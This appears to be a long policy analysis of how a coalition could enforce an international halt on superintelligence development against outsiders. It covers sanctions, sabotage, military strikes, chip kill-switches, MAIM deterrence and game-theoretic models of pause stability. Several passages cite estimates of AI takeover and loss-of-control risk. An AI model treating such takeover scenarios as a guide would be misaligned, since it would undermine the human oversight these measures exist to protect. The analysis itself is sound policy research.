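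MIRI's draft agreement keeps this stage short between members. A member that receives a complaint would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the US-China Executive Council then called for an inspection, the member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. A complaint could therefore lead to an inspection in about a week if the Council agreed quickly, but an outsider could ignore all of these deadlines.

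The draft has a faster procedure for responding to outsiders. Any single member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may take what the draft calls protective actions, which the Council reviews afterwards. The decision could therefore take only as long as one government needs to make up its mind, and a Council member sympathetic to the outsider could not delay the response. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own attack had been unjustified. Smaller members would have to trust both countries not to use superintelligence as a pretext for an attack.

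Even one determined government can take months to act. Israel bombed Syria's reactor about five months after getting photographs of it, and the case for acting was clearer than it would probably be for a data centre.

### How long each measure takes to work

The draft sets out measures of increasing severity, starting with trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. The last resort is protective actions, which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A government that took one would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it would stop, and it could not annex territory or use the action to change the regime. In emergencies it could take protective action without trying the milder measures first.

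Scher and colleagues do not estimate how long any of these measures would take, but they cite precedents for most of them, which allow rough guesses.

Sanctions are slow. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted limits eight and a half years later, in July 2015. Sanctions on North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006 have not ended its programme. An earlier case was faster. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it signed a deal with the United States 19 months later. The American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental in reaching the deal, which later collapsed. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and a government secretly trying to build a superintelligence is probably adventurous.

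Sabotage works faster but does less lasting damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Saboteurs could corrupt an AI project's training data or damage its cooling system, but the project could make repairs and restart from a saved copy of its model. The saboteurs would first have to get into the project's systems, which could take months or years if the laboratory were secret and well guarded.

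Military operations are the coalition's quickest option. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. In June 2025 the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites nine days after Israel began to. Planning and deploying forces takes longer than the strikes, perhaps weeks or months for a government that has not prepared.

| Measure | Rough time until it works | What the outsider still has |
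|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | 1.5 to 9 years, if ever | everything, until it chooses to stop |
| Ban on chip sales | years, as old chips fail | the chips it already owns |
| Sabotage by hacking | months or years to prepare, then days | its chips, staff and saved models |
| Seizing or bombing chips | weeks or months to prepare, then days | its staff, its knowledge and any hidden copies |

In the invented example at the start, the coalition had five months to shut down a project after deciding to act. If these guesses are right, only sabotage or force could work that fast, and only if the coalition had largely prepared them beforehand. A coalition that tried sanctions for a year, then spent six months preparing and carrying out sabotage, and then three months organising a strike would take 21 months. It could save most of the last nine months by preparing the attacks while the sanctions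 were running.

A strike and a ban on chip sales work best together. Since a new data centre can take as little as four months to build, an outsider that could buy new chips might recover from a strike within a year. If it couldn't buy any, the strike would leave it without most of its computing power for as long as the ban held.

The middle-power plan also saves time because its joint penalties are fixed in advance, so members would not have to negotiate a response during a crisis. The penalties run from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and a broad embargo to full isolation. Imposing them together would also spread any retaliation across the members. But the outsiders in that plan include the United States, which could make offers or threats to each member separately until some gave way. Fixing the penalties in advance also shortens only the decision, and economic isolation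 would probably still take years to hurt a large economy.

### Switches built into the chips

A coalition could also build its response into the hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips. They also suggest locks that would require several governments to keep approving a chip's use, so that if a country left the agreement, its chips would stop working. Either device would cut response time from months to days or less. Their own draft agreement includes neither, because it keeps deterrent measures to a minimum.

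Locks of this kind could also work on an outsider's chips, if the chips were made after the coalition began fitting the locks. Older chips are harder to lock. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that manufacturers could add such controls to existing chips, including Nvidia's H100, by updating their firmware. Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline the update. An outsider that had gathered 10,000 chips before the halt would decline it, so the coalition would have to go back to the ladder.

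### Small states and nuclear-armed ones

How far a coalition can escalate depends on how the outsider can retaliate. Iran could fire missiles back in 2025, but it could not destroy its attackers. No country has attempted a similar attack on an established nuclear power's arsenal or laboratories. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

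A nuclear-armed outsider with few chips, such as North Korea, would probably need many years to reach superintelligence. The coalition could rely on denying it chips and on repeated sabotage, and might never need to bomb anything. A non-nuclear state with many chips would be more urgent, but the coalition could threaten it with force. A state with both nuclear weapons and many chips would be the hardest to deal with. China, if it stayed outside the coalition, might need only months or a few years, and every measure that works within months would risk nuclear war, which would slow the coalition's response.

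### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that nuclear powers can restrain each other. If one state came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project for fear that the state would dominate them or lose control of the system. Knowing this, no state would try to gain a monopoly. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers and needs no treaty, as long as everyone understands it.

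The sabotage they describe would escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what a rival was doing. Hackers and bribed or blackmailed insiders might then secretly disrupt its training runs, which often go wrong for innocent reasons, making sabotage harder to recognise. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants would come next, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep this from turning into a general war, the three want states to make the stages public, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services.

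*Superintelligence Strategy* is sceptical of halts that depend on goodwill. It argues that militaries want the very capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that states would abandon a treaty with no threat of force behind it. A halt coalition could accept that argument and use MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) to enforce a halt against a superpower. But MAIM would have to last longer than the paper intends, since it opposes continuing the standoff for decades.

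Delaney tests the idea by breaking it into three claims, with the United States as the country that races and China as the one that responds. He thinks it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he thinks it about 60% likely that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If China carried out those attacks, he thinks it about 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

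The first figure is below 100% partly because even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear missile, so China might feel safe. China might also expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models. On the third claim, he thinks American voters would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably agree to limit its own AI in return. Hawks in Washington might still treat negotiation as surrender or dismiss the threats as a bluff.

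A halt coalition facing a superpower would be somewhat better placed. By agreeing to the halt, its members would have accepted that a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable, which is close to Delaney's first claim. If that claim is taken as certain, his other two figures give 36%. Those figures are one analyst's judgements about a different situation, and a coalition of many states might be slower to attack than China alone. A six-month delay would also do little for a halt meant to last decades, unless the rival then agreed to join.

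Burying data centres would be one way to defeat the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground site takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, or three to five years for a gigawatt site that would otherwise take one. They add that such a project would cost several hundred billion dollars and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. But their argument concerns the world's largest computers, and they say that cooling is much harder underground at that scale than in smaller facilities. A site with 10,000 chips, about the size of the Syrian reactor building, would be much easier to bury, and the patient outsiders in the earlier calculations need nothing larger. Outsiders could also train one model across many scattered sites, if someone made that method work well enough.

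In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, part of a RAND project on the geopolitics of advanced AI, Mazarr doubts that threatening to attack a rival's AI projects would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and constant fear of a surprise attack would leave both ready to strike because of a misreading. He adds that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could probably prevent the attack, so the threat gives countries a reason to hurry.

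He proposes mutual assurance instead. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would watch each other closely and keep up in AI so that neither feared falling decisively behind. They would also protect their societies and computing systems well enough to survive an attack and retaliate. He expects superintelligence to come gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side could take control of the world, so neither would need to strike first.

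If he is right about that, the race to superintelligence is less dangerous than supporters of a halt believe, at least as a contest between states. But his plan would not help a coalition enforce a halt. Under his plan, both countries would keep advancing AI and would hide and disperse their computing systems, which would make projects harder to find and stop.

MIRI does not rely on deterrence either, because it expects some governments and companies to find the prize too attractive for any threat to put them off. It compares the halt to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, which aimed to defeat Germany rather than deter it. On that view, the coalition must be able to physically stop a project before it succeeds, so the times in the table matter even if the coalition's threats are credible.

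### Restarting the coalition's own programme

A coalition that could not stop an outsider could still try to stay ahead of it by restarting its own AI development. How soon it could restart would depend on what it had kept during the halt.

The chips take longest to replace. If members had kept using them for existing AI services, as MIRI's draft allows, engineers could return them to training in perhaps weeks, or months if the coalition had connected them through slow cables to prevent training. If members had destroyed the chips and the chip factories, a restart could take a decade or more, and an outsider with a few thousand old chips might reach superintelligence first.

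Models are quicker to replace, as long as the coalition has kept the training data and code. Repeating the largest published training run would take nearly four months with 100,000 H100-equivalents, or under two weeks with a million. A well-equipped coalition would therefore lose little time by deleting the strongest models to prevent theft, but it would need to guard the data and code instead.

Expertise is harder to preserve, because many of the few hundred researchers who matter most would have retired or changed fields after ten years of a ban. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work from 1994 so that they would not sell their skills. A similar scheme could pay AI researchers to study the safety of existing models, which would keep some of their knowledge fresh. But it would also keep a trained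 team available to any member that decided to cheat.

Legal requirements could delay a restart as much as the engineering. Finke chose his four-month notice period to match the fastest data-centre build. Suppose an outsider that already has its chips starts building a data centre on 1 January. A signatory that detects the build and gives notice immediately is free to restart in May, just as the outsider's data centre is ready. A signatory that doesn't detect it until March is free to restart in July, when the outsider has already been training for two months.

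Finke's four-month figure assumes that the limit on training is high, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run, and that signatories cannot prevent or predict an outsider's purchases. With a limit as low as MIRI's, the outsider could use a much smaller building and finish it sooner. Four months is already a short notice period for a treaty. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer ones, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

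A country could not restart by leaving MIRI's agreement, because it would have to give up its AI chips or disable them under supervision during its 12 months' notice. The United States and China could restart together by raising the limits through the Council, and the new limits could take effect as soon as both agreed. If only one of them wanted to restart, it would have to break the agreement.

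An agreement with no withdrawal clause might still allow an exit. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks the most likely such change is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. But this rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and they would have foreseen this one, since it is among the main objections to any halt. A withdrawal clause covering this case would be safer than having to argue about it during a crisis.

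### What restarting would not solve

If the coalition halted because nobody could build a superintelligence safely, an outsider's progress would not change that. Hendrycks and colleagues think that letting AI systems improve AI at full speed would be highly likely to lead to a loss of control, even with today's best safeguards. A coalition that restarted in response to an outsider would be under pressure to do this.

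A restart forced by an outsider would also come before the coalition's own conditions for restarting had been met. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had built up a record of success over many years, and Finke would have a new organisation spend its first five years working out what the conditions should be.

If the coalition restarted its own project, that would not stop the outsider either. Suppose the two projects each had an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If both finished, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19%. To keep it at 10%, the coalition would have to finish first and then use a system it had built in a hurry to shut the outsider down.

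Governments that mainly fear a hostile power might still accept that risk. Restarting would also make sense if alignment research had gone well during the halt and needed only a little more time. A coalition could raise its limits by one step, enough to stay ahead of an outsider that was still far behind. But each step would give the outsider better models to copy or steal, and would leave everyone closer to superintelligence.

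## How much margin is there, and does it last?

A coalition that plans to restart its own programme needs to know how long it can pause before an outsider catches up, and whether that margin changes as the halt goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate both for a pause between two rivals. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind, which resemble the United States and China. On Gan's assumptions, a leader that stops stays ahead for about a year, but the time it has to respond to a cheating rival shrinks with every month of the pause.

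### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan divides the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, the gains it makes by drawing on the leader's work. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and slows as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. The follower therefore has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

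In symbols, let a be the capability that own research adds each month, d the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and G the gap on the day the leader halts. Diffusion then adds dG a month at first, and the ratio of diffusion to own research is u = dG/a. After the halt, the gap shrinks every month by a plus d times whatever is left of it. It reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u) / d

months, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the catch-up time.

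Gan compares it with the raw lead, the number of months by which the follower trailed before the halt. If the follower was keeping pace, its lag was the gap divided by its speed, G / (a + dG), which simplifies to u / (d(1 + u)). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that copied almost nothing (u close to 0) would take as many months to catch up as it was behind. The more it had relied on copying, the longer it would take.

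The inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the group drew up in about a week in the summer of 2026. The paper puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress depends on American work. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2, which implies that u is about 3.9 and that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. The same reasoning gives 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag. Nobody has measured this share directly, and Gan infers it from two rough estimates.

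| u | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time after a 6-month lag | Catch-up time after a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 50% | 8 months | 33 months |
| 3.9 | 80% | 12 months | 48 months |
| 15.8 | 94% | 18 months | 72 months |

The last column applies if the United States and China halt together. MIRI's researchers thought the next developer would need a couple of years to catch up. If that country had stayed 24 months behind and 80% of its progress had come from diffusion, it would need four years. A country with few chips and few researchers probably copies more than China does, so it would take even longer.

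The doubling depends on the assumption that copying slows as the gap closes. That is plausible for research skill, since the leader has published least about its newest methods. It is less plausible for finished models, because a country that downloads an open model closes most of the gap at once, at least as a user, and one that steals the leader's weights closes all of it.

### Beyond the frozen frontier

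Before the halt, the follower moves as fast as the leader, at a(1 + u). Once it catches up with the halted leader, it has nobody left to copy and slows to a. If speeds are otherwise constant, a stretch that would have taken the leader 18 months takes the follower 18(1 + u) months, which is 36 months when u is 1 and 88 months when u is 3.9.

For an outsider with a 24-month lag, the two parts add up to 69 months in the first case and 136 in the second. A coalition that needed 18 months for the final stretch could restart as late as month 51 or month 118, respectively, and still finish at the same time as the outsider. The earlier assumption that both sides cover the final stretch at the same speed was therefore unfavorable to the coalition.

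Constant speed is unrealistic for a takeoff. Gan's full calculation covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, research becomes ten times as productive over that period, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. Both countries' computing power doubles every six months. At the same date and with equally capable AI, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed.

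On these figures, a follower that broke out on the first day of the pause would catch up with the leader in month 12. Gan doesn't report when it would finish if the leader never restarted, but the same equations put it at about month 48. The follower would take three years to do the remaining work, which takes the leader 18 months. Even that pace depends on its stock of chips continuing to double, reaching 256 times the original by month 48.

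An outsider under an effective embargo could not do this. If its computing power stayed fixed, the same equations would give about 15 months to catch up and another 20 years for the rest. The 20-year figure depends on every guess in the model, but the contrast with three years shows how much of the margin comes from denying chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A favors heavy chip restrictions, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and guesses that this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years.

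Secrecy helps more while outsiders are catching up to the frozen frontier, and chip controls help more after that. In Gan's calculation, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Halving the growth of its research capacity, which tighter chip controls might do, lengthens it only to about 13. Beyond the frontier, there is nothing left to diffuse, so the follower's progress depends only on its own resources. A coalition that guarded its algorithms but let outsiders buy chips would therefore lose its benefit once they passed the frontier.

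### A window that shrinks

In Gan's pause, both countries stop advancing their models but keep building data centres to serve customers. The capability gap between them stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and so catches up faster. Gan assumes that quadrupling the chips doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles each year.

| When the follower starts | Its computing power | Months to draw level |
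|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 1x | 12.0 |
| After one year | 4x | 8.6 |
| After two years | 16x | 5.7 |
| After four years | 256x | about 2 |

Gan calculates the first three catch-up times, and the last comes from extending the same equations. Because catch-up times shrink during the pause, a detection standard that is safe at the start becomes unsafe later. Suppose the parties agree to find any secret programme within ten months, which leaves two months to spare when catching up takes 12. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, inspectors who take the full ten months will find the programme more than a month after the follower has overtaken the leader.

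Plan A's pause lasts five years. If these rates applied to it, inspectors in the last year would have about two months to find a programme, and the other side would have to restart within the same two months. The speed of takeoff hardly changes this, because the catch-up time depends on the gap and the follower's resources, but the growth of computing power changes it a great deal. If neither country added chips during the pause, the window would keep its original length. MIRI's plan, which limits chips more tightly, would therefore keep its margin longer than one that encourages a boom in data centres.

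Gan's follower is also weaker than China seems to be. It does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce, while China has about a sixteenth (6%) of America's computing power. By Gan's square-root rule, a sixteenth of the chips gives a quarter of the research speed. In the paper's nearest case, where the follower has 27% of the leader's research speed, the catch-up time is 9.1 months at the start of the pause. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would make up the same six-month lag in 4.4 months. China's window could therefore be a quarter shorter than the headline figure, and it would shrink from there.

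### What it takes to deter a secret programme

A shorter window makes cheating more tempting. Gan calculates how much monitoring would remove the temptation by giving each outcome a value. Surviving is worth 1 to a country, and controlling the future is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one gets ahead and the other doesn't respond. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

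If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. If one advances while its rival pauses, it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the rival gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each does better by advancing whether or not the other pauses, so without monitoring they race.

Monitoring lowers the average value of cheating because a country caught in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0, instead of gaining 3.2. Let q be the chance that inspectors find a secret programme before it draws level. Cheating is then worth 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q on average, which falls to the 2.5 from cooperating when q reaches 0.32. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, inspectors could reach that chance of detection even if they took 31 months on average to find a programme.

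A 32% chance of detection is enough because the loss from a race is large compared with the gain from cheating. Any secret programme would still have a 68% chance of going undetected, but the calculation assumes that nobody would start one, since a government would gain nothing on average by cheating. However, a government may value sole control more highly than its rivals think. If sole control were worth 6 to it instead of 4, deterring it would take a 44% chance of detection, so monitoring set for 32% would not be enough.

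Someone who thinks a single secret superintelligence could kill everyone would want to catch nearly all cheats. Catching 90% of them takes six times as much monitoring as deterrence does. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for that much. Each values mutual restraint 1.5 units more than a race, so 1.5 units is the most either will spend on inspectors. At the start of the pause, that would buy a 49% chance of detection. The units and prices are invented, and Gan says no evidence guides the value of survival or control. A government that took extinction seriously would presumably value survival much more and spend more on monitoring.

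The spending limit gives the agreement an end date. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to find programmes faster to keep the chance of detection at 32%, which costs more each month. In the baseline, the window falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. From then on, inspections cost more than the countries gain from cooperating, so both would rather race.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The agreement doesn't break down then, because Gan's pause lasts 36 months and a new secret programme would no longer have time to draw level before the planned restart. If the cost doubled, neither country would sign. A slow restart also shortens the agreement, since the window has to cover the delay. A two-month delay brings the end date forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. By the same calculation, a four-month delay, the notice period Finke proposes for leaving a treaty,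 brings it forward to about month four.

Cooperation ends sooner under most changes that make Gan's two countries more alike. With the 9.1-month window that resembles China's, it lasts until month 8. If the countries have equal computing power, it never begins unless monitoring costs half as much. If the leader expected to win 60% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the weaker country would have less to gain from the pause and would leave in month 2.9.

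The terms of an agreement can also make it last longer. In one version, Gan requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, which lowers the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%. The value of cooperation rises slightly, from 2.5 to 2.6, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Inspectors who already have access to the data centres might be able to check this at little extra cost.

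### Would the leader really restart?

Monitoring deters only if the country that finds a secret programme then restarts its own. By that time its rival has already broken the agreement, and restarting would add a second racer. Gan therefore tests whether the threat is believable. Restarting regains a half share of control, worth 2, as long as there is no catastrophe. Against this, it costs an extra 0.6 in development and raises the chance of losing everything. The threat is credible if

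(1 − risk with two racers) × 2 > 0.6 + (risk with two racers − risk with one) × 1

In the baseline, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the leader does better to restart. If a race between two carries a 60% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%, the left side falls to 0.8 and the right side rises to 1.0. The leader then does better to wait and hope that its rival's project goes well. The rival can work this out, so the threat to restart no longer deters it, however good the monitoring is. The leader's better choice switches from restarting to waiting at a risk of about 53%.

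The more dangerous supporters of a halt believe a race to be, the stronger their reason for a halt, but the less credible their threat to resume racing. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan borrows, estimates a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover if the United States goes through the takeoff at full speed. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the threat is not credible for the first six months. Safety research during the pause then lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

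Lower risks cause the opposite problem. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a threat to restart is credible from the first day, but a race is no longer so bad that the countries will give up much to avoid it. At the baseline cost of monitoring, they stop cooperating almost immediately. Agreements that rely on a threat to restart work best when leaders think a race is very dangerous but still worth entering if the other side has entered it. The AI Futures Project seems to hold such a view. It thinks good regulation could cut the American risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and it would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

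A threat to destroy chips avoids part of this problem. Under Plan A, each side could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, describes this as a stalemate in which a country can destroy its rival's computing power only if it is willing to lose its own. Losing data centres would be expensive, but a government that feared catastrophe would find this threat easier to carry out than a threat to restart development, because it would slow the race rather than speed it up. But the threat would work only on chips the other side could reach, not on any that a cheat had hidden.

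### If nobody wants to race

Everything so far assumes that a country would cheat if it could get away with it, which Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, which are that the first state to build a superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, a race is terrible even for the likely winner. Its rivals would have reason to attack before it finished. A system strong enough to defeat any army would be a mortal danger if its makers lost control of it. Whoever did control it would also have overwhelming power at home, and they doubt that American democracy could survive that.

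A government that believed this would rather nobody built a superintelligence than build one itself, and would race only if it expected its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a lone racer gets 2 and the other state gets 0, although their table swaps these two numbers. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better when p exceeds one in nine. Inspectors would therefore need to provide only modest reassurance, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect.

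Another of their examples shows how a reasonable government could still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build its own. Verification that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision, even if neither government became less selfish.

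This picture differs from Gan's because of how dangerous a lone secret project is assumed to be for the country running it. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe with one racer at 20%, which makes undetected cheating worth more than cooperating. If the chance is above 34%, even undetected cheating is worth less than cooperating, and the same values produce a trust dilemma.

| Risk with one racer | Risk with two racers | Race unopposed | Both pause | Both race | Wait while the rival races | What follows |
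|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | each wants to cheat, and the threat to restart is credible |
| 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | each wants to cheat, and the threat is empty |
| 35% | 40% | 2.45 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 | nobody wants to cheat on a rival that is pausing |

Katzke and Futerman also think that enforcement would rarely be necessary, because no informed state would want to defect. That may hold between two governments that share their view of the dangers. President Trump's remark after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins" fits the first row better than the last. Finke has to assume that signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba at one in three or higher. A halt also has to stop every state that could build a superintelligence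 from doing so, and any government that thought it could control one would again face the prisoner's dilemma.

Neither calculation accounts for the military secrets that inspections can reveal while proving compliance. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that this exposure is the main reason arms control is rare. Gan counts only the money spent on inspectors, so monitoring is probably a greater burden than Gan estimates, and the agreement would probably end sooner. Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be mild for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms made large clusters unnecessary.

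### From two signatories to an outsider

In Gan's game, two countries have signed the agreement and each decides whether to keep it. The coalition could also threaten an outsider with a restart, but without inspectors on the ground, its chance of finding the outsider's project might well fall below the 32% that deters a signatory. The dates of month 18.9 and month 31.8 are therefore a poor guide to how long a halt would last against outsiders. The catch-up formula and the effect of growing computing power apply to outsiders much better, since they don't depend on whether a country has signed.

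Gan also treats an agreement as lost once the follower overtakes the frozen frontier. But a halt on superintelligence fails only if the follower goes on to build it, and in Gan's calculation the follower usually doesn't get there first. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower leads from month 12. When the leader restarts at month 36, it still finishes first, in month 39.6, because it does research about eight times as fast at the same level and has had three years to accumulate chips.

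By the same equations, the leader could wait until about month 45 and still finish just ahead of the follower, which needs until month 48. That margin is comfortable if the coalition only wants to finish first, but much less so if it wants time for safety. By month 45 the leader would have about 200 times its original computing power and would go through the whole takeoff in about two months, instead of the 18 it would have taken at the start. The model also stops at AI that outperforms the best human scientists, which may be some way short of superintelligence.

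These numbers are calculated rather than measured, and they all come from one preprint. Gan used an AI model to help derive the algebra and write the code, and describes the calibration as illustrative. The direction of the effects is more reliable than the dates. Under a wide range of inputs, a follower that depends on copying slows down as it catches up with a halted leader, and a growing stock of chips shortens the warning time. For instance, doubling the length of the takeoff to 36 months moves the end of cooperation only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

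### What uncertainty does to the margin

A coalition would not know any of these times in advance. Suppose its best estimate is that an outsider needs 36 months to reach superintelligence, and that the coalition needs 12 to detect the project, decide to act and shut it down. If so, the coalition succeeds with two years to spare. But 36 months is only the middle of a range, and the risk is the chance that the outsider needs less than 12.

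A lognormal distribution is a reasonable way to describe such a range. It treats half the estimate and twice the estimate as equally likely errors. Its log-spread measures how wide the range is. With a log-spread of 0.5, the true time has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 22 and 59 months. With a log-spread of 1, that interval widens to between 13 and 98 months.

| Log-spread | Two-thirds range | Chance that a 12-month response is too slow | Response time that keeps the chance at 1% |
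|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 to 59 months | 1.4% | 11 months |
| 1 | 13 to 98 months | 14% | 3.5 months |
| 1.5 | 8 to 161 months | 23% | 1 month |

Every row has the same best estimate and the same coalition response time, but failure is ten times as likely in the second row as in the first. With a log-spread of 1, the coalition could cut the chance of failure to 3.7% by halving its response time to six months, or by using tighter chip controls to double the outsider's median time to six years.

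Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published takeoff forecasts have medians of nine to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. If those forecasts were lognormal, the log-spread would be between about 0.7 and 2.4, depending on which median goes with which 90th percentile. But the 90th percentiles describe slow takeoffs, which are the safer ones, and a forecaster who thinks takeoff could last 15 years need not think it could last only 15 days.

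When a takeoff might begin is just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, partly because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before that point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises that model for its sensitivity to one of its 33 parameters. Changing that parameter, which describes whether the length of task AI can handle grows faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. A coalition planning its response time would have to choose between such models, and it couldn't test its choice without doing the research it had banned.

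The response time is uncertain too. If it also had a log-spread of 0.5 around 12 months, the 1.4% in the first row would rise to 6%. Syria's reactor took six years to find and five months to destroy, so most of that uncertainty would be about how long detection takes.

The risk also rises with the number of outsiders. If ten of them each had an independent 1.4% chance of beating the coalition, the chance that at least one did would be 13%. In practice their chances would be correlated, because a discovery that made superintelligence cheap to build would help all of them. That would bring the figure below 13%, but it could also mean that the coalition faces several successful projects in the same year.

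## Would military or economic gains short of superintelligence end the halt first?

A halt can end long before any outsider comes near superintelligence. A member might leave because an outsider's hackers had broken into its power grid, or because its companies were losing customers to foreign rivals with better AI. Each member therefore has a threshold, the outsider advantage at which it would rather leave than stay. The halt fails at the lowest threshold among the members it cannot do without, which means the United States, China and probably the countries that make advanced chips. If that threshold lies below superintelligence, the original condition is too weak, and the coalition has to satisfy this one instead:

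outsider's time to the lowest such threshold > detection lag + decision time + response time

In the invented example, the outsider would reach the frozen frontier in month 24 and superintelligence in month 36, but the coalition stops it in month 18. Suppose an indispensable member would leave the coalition once the outsider was four months past the frozen frontier. The deadline then moves from month 36 to month 28, and the coalition still has 10 months to spare. But if the outsider hides its work for 20 months instead of 10, the coalition doesn't stop it until month 28, just as the member leaves. If superintelligence were the only deadline, the coalition would still have eight months to spare.

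A member's threshold for leaving depends on what it would gain. If its own programme could not remove the outsiders' advantage, leaving would be pointless. The threshold also depends on what the other members do, since each one that leaves adds its resources to the outsiders'. Suppose five members each hold 3% of the world's AI chips and would leave when outsiders held 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 18%. If outsiders hold 9%, nobody leaves. At 10% the first member leaves, which raises the outsiders' share to 13%, and the other four follow in turn.

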